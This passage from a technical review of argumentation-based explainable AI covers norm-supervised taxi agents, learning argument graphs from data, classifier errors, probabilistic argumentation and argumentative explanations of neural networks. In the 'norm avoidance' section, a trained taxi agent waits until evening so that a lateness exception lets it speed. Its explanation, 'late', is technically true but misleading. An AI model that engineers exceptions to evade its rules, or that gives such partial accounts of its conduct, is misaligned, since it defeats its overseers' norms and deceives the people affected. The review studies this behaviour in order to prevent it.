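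*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) describes supervisors that intervene more directly, by blocking actions, adding punishments for violations, or both. If a supervisor blocks stopping when the taxi is choosing an action, the reason for the block explains why the taxi did not stop, but not why it chose the action it did from those remaining.

### The Taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a 10 × 10 grid of road, pavement and walls. The taxi collects a passenger and delivers them to a building for a reward of 100. It loses 1 point for each move, or 0.5 if it moves fast, and 10 for hitting a wall. One passenger waits on the road and another in a parking spot, where the taxi loses 5 extra points for collecting them. Each episode lasts at most 60 steps.

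Three norms ban driving on the pavement, moving fast and stopping on the road. Their exceptions depend on things such as the time of day, whether the taxi has a passenger and whether a parking spot is near. Alcaraz trained a strict agent and one with a tolerance margin in the first three versions of the grid, then compared them in a fourth. Training runs in the first two versions lasted two million steps, or about ten minutes on a laptop.

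| Version | Change | Best reward without violations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | none | 79 | 77, after the agent quickly learned to avoid violations |
| Taxi-B | time costs nothing until the taxi has a passenger; bonus for collecting one | 140.5 | 140.5, with no violations |
| Taxi-C | at random, with 10% probability, the speeding ban applies despite any exception | not reported | the agent obeyed the imposed ban |
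| Taxi-D | a shortcut crosses one square of pavement | not reported | the strict agent avoided the shortcut; the tolerant one (δ = 1) took it, for one violation and more reward |

In Taxi-A, the taxi lost two points by stepping back instead of collecting its passenger, because its description of the state did not show when morning was about to turn into day. In Taxi-B, average reward and violations both fell early in training. The agent had learned to collect the passenger on the road, then learned that this broke a norm, and needed more time to find the one in the parking spot.

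The Taxi-C experiment tests human control over norms. An operator can add a label to the state that forces a norm to apply, switches it off or leaves the decision to the judge. The agent has to train with these labels to learn how to respond to them, so the experiment imposes them at random. Alcaraz suggests protecting sensitive norms from this control, since an attacker could switch them off.

These results show that the agent can learn from the judge's verdicts, but an ordinary program could have produced the same verdicts, as with the Busy Barracks hints. Alcaraz did not compare the agents with Neufeld's original design or with a learner that simply paid a penalty, and did not report how much the results varied across repeated training runs. The test environment was a simple simulated grid, like most of those Rago and colleagues found in work combining argumentation with reinforcement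 learning. Larger norm graphs should be practical to compute, since Alcaraz computed the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks in about 6 milliseconds. Whether the agent learns as well with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, is a question for future work.

### Learning the arguments from data

A taxi company can pay somebody to write its avatar, but passengers are unlikely to draw an argument graph of their views on speeding. Alcaraz proposes learning such graphs from records of behaviour in two steps. The first relies on existing methods to identify the norms. One of these methods, by Cranefield and co-authors, compares how probable the observed behaviour would be with and without a given norm. The second step finds exceptions to the norms with an algorithm called ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star).

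ARIA needs a dataset in which each row describes a situation and records whether the agent made a particular decision. It turns each possible value of each attribute, such as "safety = high", into an argument. It divides continuous measurements into intervals, so a length from 0 to 10 might produce one argument for 0–2, another for 2–4, and so on.

Two further arguments are always active. The target, τ, stands for the decision. The other, λ, stands for no fact and can attack only τ. It lets arguments support the decision without a separate support relation, because an argument that attacks λ defends τ.

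The algorithm starts with τ alone and searches for a graph that predicts the recorded decisions. At each step it adds an attack, computes the grounded extension for each row and predicts that the agent took the decision if τ is accepted. Its score for a graph is

number of wrong predictions + number of attacks / (number of arguments)²

The second term is always below 1, so the search minimizes errors first and uses the number of attacks to break ties. It excludes mutual attacks and attacks between values of the same attribute, since a car cannot have both low and high safety. Rago and colleagues describe an earlier method by Ayoobi and co-authors that also builds arguments from attributes and values but updates them as new cases arrive.

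The finished network of attacks is called the universal graph. To explain one decision, ARIA removes every argument that does not match the facts of the case, keeping τ and λ. The result is the contextual graph. If τ's acceptance or rejection in this graph matches the recorded decision, the methods of Fan and Toni and of Borg and Bex can extract an explanation from it.

Alcaraz illustrates this with a dataset of car ratings, taking "very good" as the target. One car has a medium price, cheap maintenance, three doors, at least five seats, a medium boot and high safety. The contextual graph accepts the target, and the explanation consists of the target and three facts: the medium price, the medium boot and the five or more seats. The price attacks λ. The number of seats counters an objection based on the car having only three doors.

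The explanation omits high safety, although most buyers would count it in the car's favour. Alcaraz says that high safety was not sufficient without a medium boot, which suggests that high safety is an objection in the graph and the boot is the reply. This can produce the right ratings, because the algorithm only has to match the data. But an "attack" in such a graph may be a pattern that helps prediction rather than something a person would recognise as a reason against the conclusion.

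### How accurate the learned graphs are

Alcaraz compared three versions of ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds a boundary between classes. The variant n-ARIA adds arguments that are active when a fact is absent, and the bipolar variant adds support between arguments. The table shows the mean accuracy in percent ± the standard deviation over ten runs, with 70% of the data used for training and 30% for testing.

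| Dataset | Support vector machine | ARIA | n-ARIA | Bipolar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional voting | 95.6 ± 1.5 | 95.7 ± 1.9 | – | 95.9 ± 3.2 |
| Breast cancer | 95.1 ± 0.9 | 94.4 ± 1.2 | 95.6 ± 1.4 | 94.3 ± 1.4 |
| Heart disease | 57.8 ± 2.4 | 79.3 ± 3.0 | 78.7 ± 2.4 | 70.7 ± 12.5 |
| Iris flowers | 96.0 ± 2.6 | 93.3 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 3.6 | 93.5 ± 2.6 |
| Wine | 99.1 ± 1.2 | 91.7 ± 6.4 | 92.4 ± 5.7 | 96.7 ± 7.1 |
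| Thyroid | 93.5 ± 1.8 | 94.3 ± 0.5 | 93.1 ± 1.7 | 97.0 ± 3.3 |

ARIA averages 91.5% across the six datasets and the baseline 89.5%. ARIA's lead comes entirely from the heart disease dataset, where the baseline's 57.8% is low enough to suggest that it was poorly set up for the task. Without that dataset, the baseline averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%. Losing two points could be acceptable in exchange for a graph that people can inspect. The bipolar version nearly closes the gap at 95.5%, but it is the slowest, sometimes taking three times as long as n-ARIA.

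The extra arguments in n-ARIA let it express conditions that the basic version cannot. Alcaraz's example is a decision that should hold when exactly one of two facts, *a* and *b*, is true. Alcaraz's graph for this example fails when only *b* is true, because nothing attacks λ. A graph with four attacks would work: *a* and "not *a*" each attack the target, "not *b*" attacks *a*, and *b* attacks "not *a*".

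None of these datasets is about exceptions to norms. Alcaraz evaluated each part of the system separately, so no learned graph has yet served as an avatar for the taxi.

### Two graphs for the same choices

To examine the explanations more closely, Alcaraz used 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. ARIA and its bipolar variant had to predict whether the first of two outcomes was chosen. They learned different graphs, but both predicted 98.4% of the test cases correctly.

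In one scenario, the first outcome saves two people who were crossing legally and the second saves five who were crossing illegally. Both graphs select the first. ARIA's explanation states that the two people were crossing legally and that the outcomes do not differ in the number of children harmed. The bipolar explanation mentions only the legal crossing, because nothing in that graph can override it.

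In another scenario, the people saved by the second outcome were crossing legally, while the legal status of the others was unspecified. Both graphs show the legal crossing as the reason for rejecting the first outcome.

Alcaraz is concerned that the bipolar explanation looks the same whether a fact attacks an objection or supports the decision directly. A deeper problem is that, in the first scenario, the two graphs disagree about whether a different number of children could have changed the decision. At most one of them can be right about the role of children, so equal accuracy does not establish which explanation is faithful to the people who made the choices. More cases that combine legal crossings with different numbers of children would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

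This evaluation consists of Alcaraz's own reading of two scenarios. No participants judged the explanations, and the thesis leaves a deeper study of their intelligibility to future work.

### When the agent makes its own exception

The taxi's behaviour in Taxi-B is a problem despite its perfect score. It waits until evening to pick up its passenger, because a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and late taxis are exempt from the speeding ban. This version doesn't penalise time until the passenger gets in, so waiting doesn't lower the score. The best score of 140.5 is consistent with nine fast moves after the pick-up. The same trip at normal speed would have scored 136.

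Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent commits no violation but arranges for an exception to apply, which defeats the purpose of the norm. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people reportedly adopted dogs because dog owners could go out for walks. In an earlier experiment by Neufeld and co-authors, a version of Pac-Man was forbidden to eat ghosts unless an orange one was next to it. The agent earned points for eating ghosts, so it had an incentive to approach the orange ones.

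Suppose a passenger asks why the taxi is speeding. The judge's graph contains the ban on speeding and the argument "late", which attacks the ban. Since "late" is active and nothing attacks it, the explanation is that the taxi is late. This explanation passes every test of truth and relevance that an argumentation framework can apply to the current state. But the passenger will probably assume that heavy traffic delayed the taxi, when it actually waited for evening so that it could drive faster.

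The explanation misleads because it covers one state, while the reason for the speeding lies in an earlier action. It omits how the exception came about, just as the explanation in the priority seat dispute omitted why one player had stopped arguing. A stricter definition of lateness, perhaps measured from the booking, would remove this loophole but leave others. A designer could also add an argument such as "the taxi could have come earlier", which attacks "late". Its verifier would have to determine what would have happened if the taxi had acted differently, which no sensor can measure.

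### Teaching the agent not to create exceptions

An agent should still be able to use an exception that it had no part in creating. Alcaraz's definition of norm avoidance allows this under two conditions. The first is that something outside the agent created the exception and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal. The second is that the exception arose on a compliant route to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant route would have left the norm in force. As worded, the definition requires both conditions. A car that drives on the pavement because the only road is blocked would then count as avoiding the norm, but Alcaraz treats this behaviour as correct, so presumably either condition is enough.

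To apply this, the agent learns additional Q-values for each norm, including Q_D, which tracks whether an exception will arise. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if it takes an action that makes the exception more likely than another available action would. The agent remembers when it is responsible, and later departures from the norm count against it.

Alcaraz proposes three orders of priority:

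- **Lex** minimises violations, then departures from norms for which the agent itself created the exception, and then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two steps before reward. It tries to reach as many goals as possible, then to comply with norms even when an exception applies.
- **Lex-O** follows the same order as Lex-C, but excuses an exception that arose while the agent was taking the best route to one of its goals without expecting to break or avoid a norm.

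Alcaraz tested them in six small environments and compared them with an agent that only maximised reward. The table shows which agents behaved as Alcaraz thought they should.

| Situation | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the only road, so a car may use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but a longer legal route exists | no | no | yes | yes |
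| A home uses too little shared energy so that it may buy and store more | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A home gives energy to neighbours, which also allows it to buy more | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram waits for extra passengers, then may speed because it is late | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same at a busy stop, where serving more people is also a goal | no | yes | yes | yes |

The tram in the fifth case is the closest to the waiting taxi, and all three methods make it leave on time. In the sixth case, all three let the tram wait for the extra passengers, but they make up the delay by shortening its next stop rather than having it speed.

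The fourth case depends on a moral judgement about whether a home that shares energy should be free to buy more. Alcaraz thinks it should, and recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees. Lex-O excuses the purchase because sharing serves a separate goal, but it cannot determine whether the home would have shared without the chance to buy. A designer who gives an agent more goals also gives it more excuses for creating exceptions.

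These tests are a proof of concept. Each environment has only a handful of states and no randomness, and Alcaraz did not rerun the taxi with any of the three methods. Alcaraz acknowledges that no existing method guarantees that norm avoidance won't occur, and points out that two agents could create exceptions for each other, which a measure of individual responsibility would miss.

The memory of who created an exception could improve explanations as well as behaviour, because it contains the fact that the passenger in the speeding taxi lacked. Alcaraz uses it only to choose actions, but a supervisor that kept it could report that the taxi was speeding because it was late, and that it was late because it had waited.

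## When a classifier does the checking

The taxi's supervisor worked in a simulated grid, where a program could read every fact directly. An agent in a real building has to infer many facts from cameras, so its verifiers are often classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Classifiers make mistakes, and the argument graph handles mistaken and correct readings the same way.

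### How a wrong reading reaches the explanation

Suppose the delivery robot uses a classifier to detect crowds in a camera image of the lift. The lift is packed and nobody is getting out, but the classifier misses the crowd. The argument *b* ("the lift is crowded") stays inactive, so nothing attacks *a* ("the robot may enter"), and the robot drives in. If somebody asks why, its explanation is {*a*}, meaning that there was no objection to entering. This explanation is faithful, because the robot did enter for lack of an active objection, but it is false, because the lift was crowded.

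The care robot could reject a bad battery reading because other readings contradicted it. The lift robot has only one crowd detector, so nothing in its graph reveals the miss. The effect of an error also depends on which other arguments are active:

| Actual situation | Error | What the robot does | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| crowded, nobody getting out | misses the crowd | enters, wrongly | {*a*} |
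| crowded, nobody getting out | reports people getting out | enters, wrongly | {*a*, *c*} |
| crowded, people getting out | misses the people getting out | waits needlessly | {*b*} |
| crowded, people getting out | misses the crowd | enters, rightly | {*a*} |
| not crowded, nobody getting out | reports a crowd | waits needlessly | {*b*} |
| not crowded, nobody getting out | reports people getting out | enters, rightly | {*a*} |

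In the third row, the explanation is true because the lift is crowded, but the decision is wrong because the robot had no need to wait. In the fourth, the robot makes the right decision without detecting the crowd. The last error has no effect, because *c* matters only when *b* is active. An engineer would therefore miss some faulty readings by checking only the robot's decisions, and others by checking only whether its stated reasons were true.

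The proportion of stated reasons that are false also depends on how common the situation is. Suppose 10% of lifts are crowded, and the detector recognises 95% of the crowded ones and wrongly reports a crowd in 2% of the others. In every 1,000 lifts, it will report 95 crowds correctly and 18 wrongly. If nobody is getting out, the robot will give "the lift is crowded" as its reason 113 times, and about 16% of those explanations will be false.

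### More objections, more false alarms

Suppose the robot has five possible objections to entering, none of which applies, and each verifier wrongly returns true 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five verifiers are correct with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so at least one false objection appears in about 9.6% of decisions. With twenty objections, the figure is about 33%. To keep the rate below 1% with five objections, each verifier could be wrong only about 0.2% of the time.

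This is awkward for designers, who usually make an agent's reasoning more complete by adding arguments. Each new objection covers another danger but also makes the robot more likely to stop unnecessarily.

The designer could require two detectors to agree before an objection becomes active. If their errors are independent, both raise the same false alarm 0.04% of the time, and at least one of the five objections appears wrongly in about 0.2% of decisions. But if each detector misses 5% of real crowds, the pair misses almost 10%.

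A similar trade-off arises with a single detector. Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and the designer chooses a threshold above which the verifier returns true. Lowering the threshold for *b* catches more crowds but also causes more false alarms. The right threshold depends on the argument's place in the graph. A missed crowd and a falsely detected exit both send the robot into people, so a cautious designer would set a low threshold for *b*, which attacks entering, and a high one for *c*, which defends it.

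A threshold discards information at any setting. With a threshold of 0.5, crowd scores of 0.01 and 0.49 produce the same graph and the same explanation, although a score of 0.49 is a reason to hesitate.

### Keeping the uncertainty

An alternative is to include the probabilities in the graph. In *Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks*, Li, Oren and Norman give every argument and every attack a probability of being present. Each possible combination of arguments and attacks forms an ordinary graph with its own probability. The probability that the agent should accept an argument is the total probability of the graphs in which it should accept that argument.

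Suppose *b* is present with probability 0.3 and *c* with probability 0.5, independently, while *a* and both attacks are certain. There are four possible graphs:

| Present besides *a* | Probability | Is *a* accepted? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | yes | {*a*} |
| *c* | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | yes | {*a*} |
| *b* | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | no | {*b*} |
| *b* and *c* | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | yes | {*a*, *c*} |

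The robot should accept *a* in three of them, with a total probability of 0.85. The explanation is uncertain too. There is a 70% chance that the robot may enter because there is no crowd, and a 15% chance that it may enter because the crowd is getting out. An honest explanation would be "I could probably enter, most likely because the lift was not crowded."

The robot still has to enter or wait, so it needs a threshold. The advantage is that the designer can set it according to the acceptable risk of driving into a full lift. A 15% risk is surely too high, but with a threshold of 0.5 on the crowd score, the robot would have entered and reported no objection.

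This requires the scores to be real probabilities. If the detector gives many images a score of 0.3, about 30% of them should show crowded lifts. A classifier can rank images well even if its scores don't meet this condition, but then the figure of 0.85 would be wrong. Designers can check by comparing the scores with how often lifts are actually crowded in the building where the robot works.

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A crowd score of 0.5 could come from a clear picture of a half-full lift or from a camera with tape over the lens. In *Subjective Logic and Arguing with Evidence*, Oren, Norman and Preece treat sensors as sources of evidence within an argumentation framework based on subjective logic. That logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, so the reading from a taped-over camera can be recorded as uncertainty.

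Researchers call Li and colleagues' method the constellations approach. Anthony Hunter and Matthias Thimm, quoted in *Probabilistic Deduction* (2022), contrast it with the epistemic approach, which keeps the graph fixed and treats the agent's belief in each argument as uncertain. A robot using the epistemic approach would always have *b* in its graph, with a degree of belief, and a strong belief in *b* would normally require a weak belief in *a*.

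The constellations approach fits a verifier more closely, since a verifier determines whether an argument is in the graph at all. It can also represent which arguments an agent is aware of, as *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) points out. Li and colleagues give the example of a dialogue in which one participant is unsure what the others know. Belle could have used such a graph in the priority seat dispute to estimate the chance that Cadence was withholding a decisive fact.

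### What independence assumes

The figure of 0.85 depends on *b* and *c* being independent, meaning that whether one is present does not change the probability of the other. Li and colleagues call this a critical simplifying assumption. It is doubtful in the lift, because people are more likely to be getting out if there are people inside.

The robot should reject *a* only when *b* is present and *c* is absent. If people were getting out whenever the lift was crowded, that combination would never occur and *a* would be acceptable with probability 1. If nobody ever got out of a crowded lift, it would occur 30% of the time and the probability would be 0.70. Both cases are compatible with the original figures of 0.3 and 0.5, so without assuming independence we can conclude only that the probability is between 0.70 and 1.

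Shared equipment also creates dependence. If all five objections came from the same camera, glare might trigger them all together. The false alarm rate is 2% if they always fail together and 10% if no two ever do. If they fail independently, it is 9.6%, which is close to the worst case.

The same glare would cause two detectors that share a camera to make the same error, so the second would add little protection.

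*A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) describes a later framework that drops the independence assumption by adding uncertain support between arguments and a special argument that represents evidence. For the robot, this could mean making both *b* and *c* depend on a working camera. Someone would still have to identify that dependence and estimate its strength.

### What exact probabilities cost

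Two uncertain arguments produce four graphs, and each further uncertain argument doubles the number. Ten produce 1,024 and thirty about a billion, before counting uncertain attacks.

There is probably no shortcut that always works. Popescu and Wallner (2024) prove in *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* that counting the graphs in which a given argument is acceptable is #P-complete, even if the attacks form no loops. This makes it as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Finding the grounded extension of one such graph is easy by comparison.

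Li and colleagues therefore estimate the probability by sampling. Their program includes each argument and attack at random according to its probability, computes the grounded extension, and checks whether it contains the arguments in question. After many repetitions, the proportion of successes approaches the true probability. They estimate the number of samples needed for an error below ε, with 95% confidence, as

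*N* > 4*p*(1 − *p*) / ε² − 4

where *p* is the proportion of successes so far. For *p* = 0.85 and an error of 0.01, this gives about 5,100 samples. Halving the error roughly quadruples the number.

The formula does not include the size of the graph, so a larger graph does not require more samples, although each sample takes longer. In tests on graphs with up to 16 arguments, sampling became faster than the exact method at about 13 arguments for an error of 0.01, and at about 15 for 0.005. All the attacks in these tests were certain, which favoured the exact method.

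Sampling can still be too slow for a robot at a lift door. Alcaraz took about 6 milliseconds to compute the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments, so 5,100 samples of that size would take about half a minute. A graph with a dozen arguments would be much quicker, and the robot could add up every case instead of sampling.

Popescu and Wallner give an exact algorithm for a related question, the probability that a particular set is a complete extension. It divides the graph into small overlapping groups of arguments, stores partial results for each group, and combines them. This works best if the graph is close to a tree, as measured by tree-width, which is 1 for a tree and higher for more tangled graphs.

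In the experiments, the algorithm solved every graph with a width of at most 5 within the five-minute limit, including some with 750 arguments. It ran out of time on 8 of the 28 graphs built with a width limit of 6, and on 10 of the 28 with a limit of 7. A designer who wants exact probabilities therefore has another reason to keep the graph simple.

### Neurons as arguments

With better probabilities, the person in the corridor can judge how far to trust "the lift is crowded", but still doesn't know why the detector produced that output. The detector is a neural network with no arguments of its own. In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to supply them by treating neurons as arguments. They described their method as the first to use argumentation to explain neural networks.

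The method first selects some neurons, or groups of neurons, and records which ones influence which. It then turns each influence into an attack or a support, for example by multiplying a neuron's activation by the weight of its connection to the next neuron. A positive product counts as support and a negative one as attack. Finally, it shows the user a small part of the resulting graph.

One example is a network that sorts news articles by topic. The graph has three levels, with the words of the article at the bottom, 20 hidden filters in the middle and the predicted topic at the top. The graph for a single article had 73 arguments, so the display keeps only the strongest attackers and supporters. A filter has no meaning that a user could recognise, so the display shows each one as a cloud of the phrases that activate it most.

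The middle level is there because networks can reach similar answers in different ways. Albini and colleagues compared pairs of similar inputs that produced similar outputs, and found that the network's activations still differed by 19% to 41% on average. An explanation that lists only the important inputs would miss this difference.

They also tested the explanations on 72 people, though few systems in this field have been tested this way. The participants found the explanations comprehensible and in line with their own judgement, and rated them easier to understand than those from LIME and SHAP, two feature attribution methods that score each input for its influence on the output. But the researchers used only articles for which the network's confidence was above 95%. This was reasonable, because a strange explanation of an uncertain prediction could result from the network rather than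 the explanation method. However, the study doesn't show how people would react in doubtful cases, where the lift robot would most need help.

### Two agents argue about an image

In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) explain a classifier's prediction with a debate between two agents. The classifier ranks the possible classes for an image. The proponent argues for the top-ranked class, and the opponent argues against it by arguing for the second-ranked class.

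Each agent has a private classifier and a private bipolar framework in which every argument is a visual feature that directly attacks or supports the prediction. At the start, the proponent has only supporting features and the opponent has only attacking ones. The classifier takes the agent's current features and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 in the prediction. The agent accepts the prediction if this confidence is above a threshold and rejects it if it is below.

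Suppose the classifier labels a photograph as a cat, with dog in second place, and the threshold is 0.5. The following confidence values are invented to show the procedure:

| Turn | Feature | Proponent's confidence in "cat" | Opponent's confidence in "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1, proponent | the ear | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2, opponent | the muzzle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3, proponent | the eye | 0.70 | 0.55 |
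| 4, opponent | the coat | 0.65 | 0.55 |

When an agent receives a feature, it computes its confidence with and without that feature. If adding the feature lowers its confidence, the agent records an attack. Otherwise, it records a support. The size of the change is the feature's strength. In the first turn, the ear raises the opponent's confidence by 0.10, so the opponent records a support of strength 0.10. By the end, both agents accept "cat". The explanation is the sequence of image regions, each marked as for or against the prediction.

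If the muzzle had *raised* the proponent's confidence, the proponent would have recorded it as a support, even though the opponent offered it as an attack. The exchanges are called free because agents can disagree in this way. The earlier method in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* required them to agree on whether an argument was an attack or a support. Kori and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pizzeria, where one agent offers pineapple as an objection and the other takes it as a recommendation.

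An image classifier first converts an image into numerical features and then assigns a class to them. Kori and colleagues keep the first part, so the features come from the network itself. They replace the second part with a surrogate model trained to assign the same classes.

The surrogate replaces each original feature with the closest entry in a codebook, a limited list of typical patterns for one class. These entries serve as arguments because two agents can exchange items from a list more easily than arbitrary strings of numbers.

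The agents use reinforcement learning to learn which features to offer. Each agent's reward depends on how strongly its private classifier still favours the agent's original side, so training encourages the agents to keep disagreeing. The debate ends when they agree or when new features add little to the earlier ones, and both sides always get the same number of turns.

### How well the exchanges match the classifier

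Kori and colleagues tested the method on photographs of animal and human faces. They used classifiers trained on correct labels, classifiers trained after somebody had randomly switched 10% of the labels, and untrained classifiers with random weights. Two of their measures concern faithfulness:

- *Correctness* is the share of test images for which the surrogate gives the true label.
- *Completeness* is the share for which the surrogate, using only features from the exchange, gives the same answer as the original classifier.

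They compared the exchanges with four feature attribution methods, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and LIME. These are the results for one of the two network designs, DenseNet-121, with the best of the four methods shown as the baseline:

| Images and training | Classifier's accuracy | Correctness | Baseline | Completeness | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, correct labels | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
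| Animals, switched labels | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Animals, untrained | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Human faces, correct labels | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Human faces, switched labels | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Human faces, untrained | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.41 |

The exchanges do better in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and their lead in completeness is large. But correctness is a poor measure of faithfulness, because it compares the surrogate with the truth rather than with the classifier. A faithful copy of a bad classifier should make the same mistakes. With switched labels, the animal classifier is right on 47% of the images and its surrogate on 71%. If both figures use the same test labels, the classifier and surrogate disagree on at least 24% of the images. The same calculation gives at least 30% for human faces with switched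 labels.

The gap also appears for a good classifier. With correct labels, the animal classifier is right about 96% of the images and the surrogate is right about 78%, so only the classifier is right on at least 18% of the images.

Completeness is the better measure, and it is high for the same classifier, at 0.99. But it is odd that the surrogate matches the classifier so much better on a few features than on all of them. The test may also be too easy, because each exchange takes its features from the codebooks of the classifier's two highest-ranked classes. The surrogate may partly infer the answer from which codebooks the features came from.

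The other two measures describe the debates. *Consensus* is the share of exchanges that end in agreement, and the *persuasion rate* is the share in which the opponent adopts the proponent's initial view. Because training encourages disagreement, Kori and colleagues read high values as a sign that features of one class have leaked into the codebook of another. They expected more leakage when labels were switched, and consensus on the animal images rose from 0.24 to 0.44.

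A consensus of 0.24 means that about three-quarters of the debates about the best animal classifier ended without agreement. In those cases, the user sees features on both sides but no resolution, even though the classifier assigned a class. An unresolved debate could be useful if it showed that the image was hard to classify. But three-quarters of the images are presumably not hard for a classifier that is 96% accurate, so the disagreement probably has more to do with how the agents learned.

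Kori and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that agents debating an untrained classifier agree less and persuade each other less. For the untrained animal classifier, consensus was only 0.26, but the persuasion rate was 0.77, the highest of the three. The opponent therefore adopted the proponent's initial view in 77% of the exchanges. In at least 51%, the opponent adopted that view and the two still disagreed at the end, which can happen only if the proponent had abandoned it.

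The experiments had no human participants. The arguments are also unnamed image patches, and Kori and colleagues suggest asking experts what the patches mean.

### Why a correct explanation can leave out most of the effects

Both neuron graphs and exchanges label each feature as for or against a prediction. Potyka, Yin and Toni, in *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI*, show how much such labels can miss. Unlike Kori and colleagues, they call an explanation correct if every effect it shows is real, and complete if it shows every real effect.

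An empty graph is correct but explains nothing. A more useful method might draw a support only if a feature always raises the classifier's confidence, and an attack only if the feature always lowers it, whatever the values of the other features. Checking this for one of 20 yes-or-no features means trying all 524,288 combinations of the other 19. The resulting graph is correct but can still be almost empty.

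A classifier might return "yes" when exactly one of two features is present, a kind of decision that ARIA could express only with extra arguments. Adding the first feature raises the confidence in "yes" if the second is absent and lowers it if the second is present. Neither feature has a consistent effect, so the graph has no edges, even though these two features alone determine the result. Potyka and colleagues give a more ordinary example from lending, where an applicant's degree may matter if their income is low but not if it is high.

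Increasing a single feature can also raise a classifier's confidence at some values and lower it at others. One example is an anomaly detector whose confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*²)), where *x* is the signed distance from normal. It reports an anomaly when the confidence reaches 0.7, which means *x* is above about 0.92 or below about −0.92. Increasing *x* raises the confidence if *x* is positive but lowers it if *x* is negative, so "*x* supports an anomaly" is wrong for negative values. Blood pressure is a similar case, since both high and low values can signal a health risk.

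The remedy is to use more specific arguments. A designer can replace "blood pressure" with "high blood pressure" and "low blood pressure", or add arguments that represent two features together, but 20 features already make 190 pairs. In a large neural network, it is also hard to find where a feature's effect changes direction. Intervals that are too wide hide or misstate effects, while narrow ones fill the graph with arguments.

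At the other extreme, some bipolar graphs represent many neural networks exactly. These graphs are correct and complete, but Potyka and colleagues point out that such a graph can be as hard to understand as the network. They conjecture that a simple graph with one argument per feature can be both correct and complete only if each feature always pushes the prediction in its own fixed direction, regardless of the other features.

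Free exchanges avoid part of this problem, because an agent judges each feature in the context of the features it already has. Whether a feature is labelled a support or an attack then depends on the order in which features arrive. If an agent's private classifier responds only when exactly one of two features is present, the first to arrive counts as a support and the second as an attack. A user who sees "the eye counts against cat" might not realise that the eye would have counted in favour if it had come first.

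### What a surrogate leaves unproved

Suppose the lift's crowd detector learned from pictures taken in a building where the corridor lights were dimmed outside working hours. The lifts were usually full when the lights were bright, so the detector learned to respond to the light. A surrogate that responds to heads could give the same answers as the detector on every test image from that building. In the debate, one agent would point at heads and the other at empty floor, and the robot would explain that the lift was crowded because there were heads in the picture. In a building that is bright all night, the detector would report crowds in empty lifts, and users could not tell from the explanation that anything was wrong.

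Agreement on test images therefore shows that two models give the same answers, but not that they do so for the same reasons. Kori and colleagues reduce the risk that the reasons differ by taking their features from the original network, so the surrogate starts from the same information. This does not prove that the original network uses those features as the debate suggests. Kori and colleagues describe their surrogate as a faithful representation of the classifier, and the exchanges as more faithful than conventional explanations, but both of their faithfulness measures compare only answers. They leave to future work the question of whether the exchanges can reveal shortcuts such as the lights.

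A more direct test would change the image and run the original detector again. If covering the heads leaves the crowd score unchanged, the heads were not the reason for it. If dimming the image makes the score drop sharply, the detector was probably responding to the light. The test needs only the network's outputs, but somebody has to think of the right change, and the edited image may be unlike anything in the detector's training data.

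A classifier that itself reasons with arguments doesn't need a surrogate. *Deep Arguing* (2026) describes one that classifies a new image by comparing it with past cases, which serve as arguments for and against each class. In one example, it has to decide whether a picture shows a ship or a truck. It treats all but one of the past trucks as irrelevant to the new picture. Only one of the past ships is treated as irrelevant, and that one was photographed from above. The argument for "ship" ends up stronger, so the classifier chooses that class.

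This explanation is intrinsic because the classifier computed its answer from the same graph, although the user sees only the stronger connections between the relevant classes. The strength of each connection is still a learned number. The graph shows that the trucks were irrelevant, but not which part of the picture made them irrelevant. A classifier that had learned to recognise ships by the water around them could produce the same graph.

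## Language model agents that argue for their outputs

Explaining an image classifier through argumentation requires someone to turn its neurons or features into arguments. A language model can write its own arguments, in plain English and for either side of almost any question. This removes most of the work of building an argument graph, but the model can write a false argument as fluently as a true one. Readers therefore need to know what each argument was checked against, which could be the model's own judgement, a document, or an observation such as a sensor reading or a tool's output.

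### Scoring arguments for and against a claim

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, describe a system that relies on a language model's own judgement. The model writes one argument supporting a claim and one attacking it. It can then do the same for each of those arguments, giving a graph of depth 2 with seven arguments, including the claim. The model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is on its own. An ordinary program then calculates the claim's strength, taking all the arguments into account, and the system returns "true" if the result is above 0.5.

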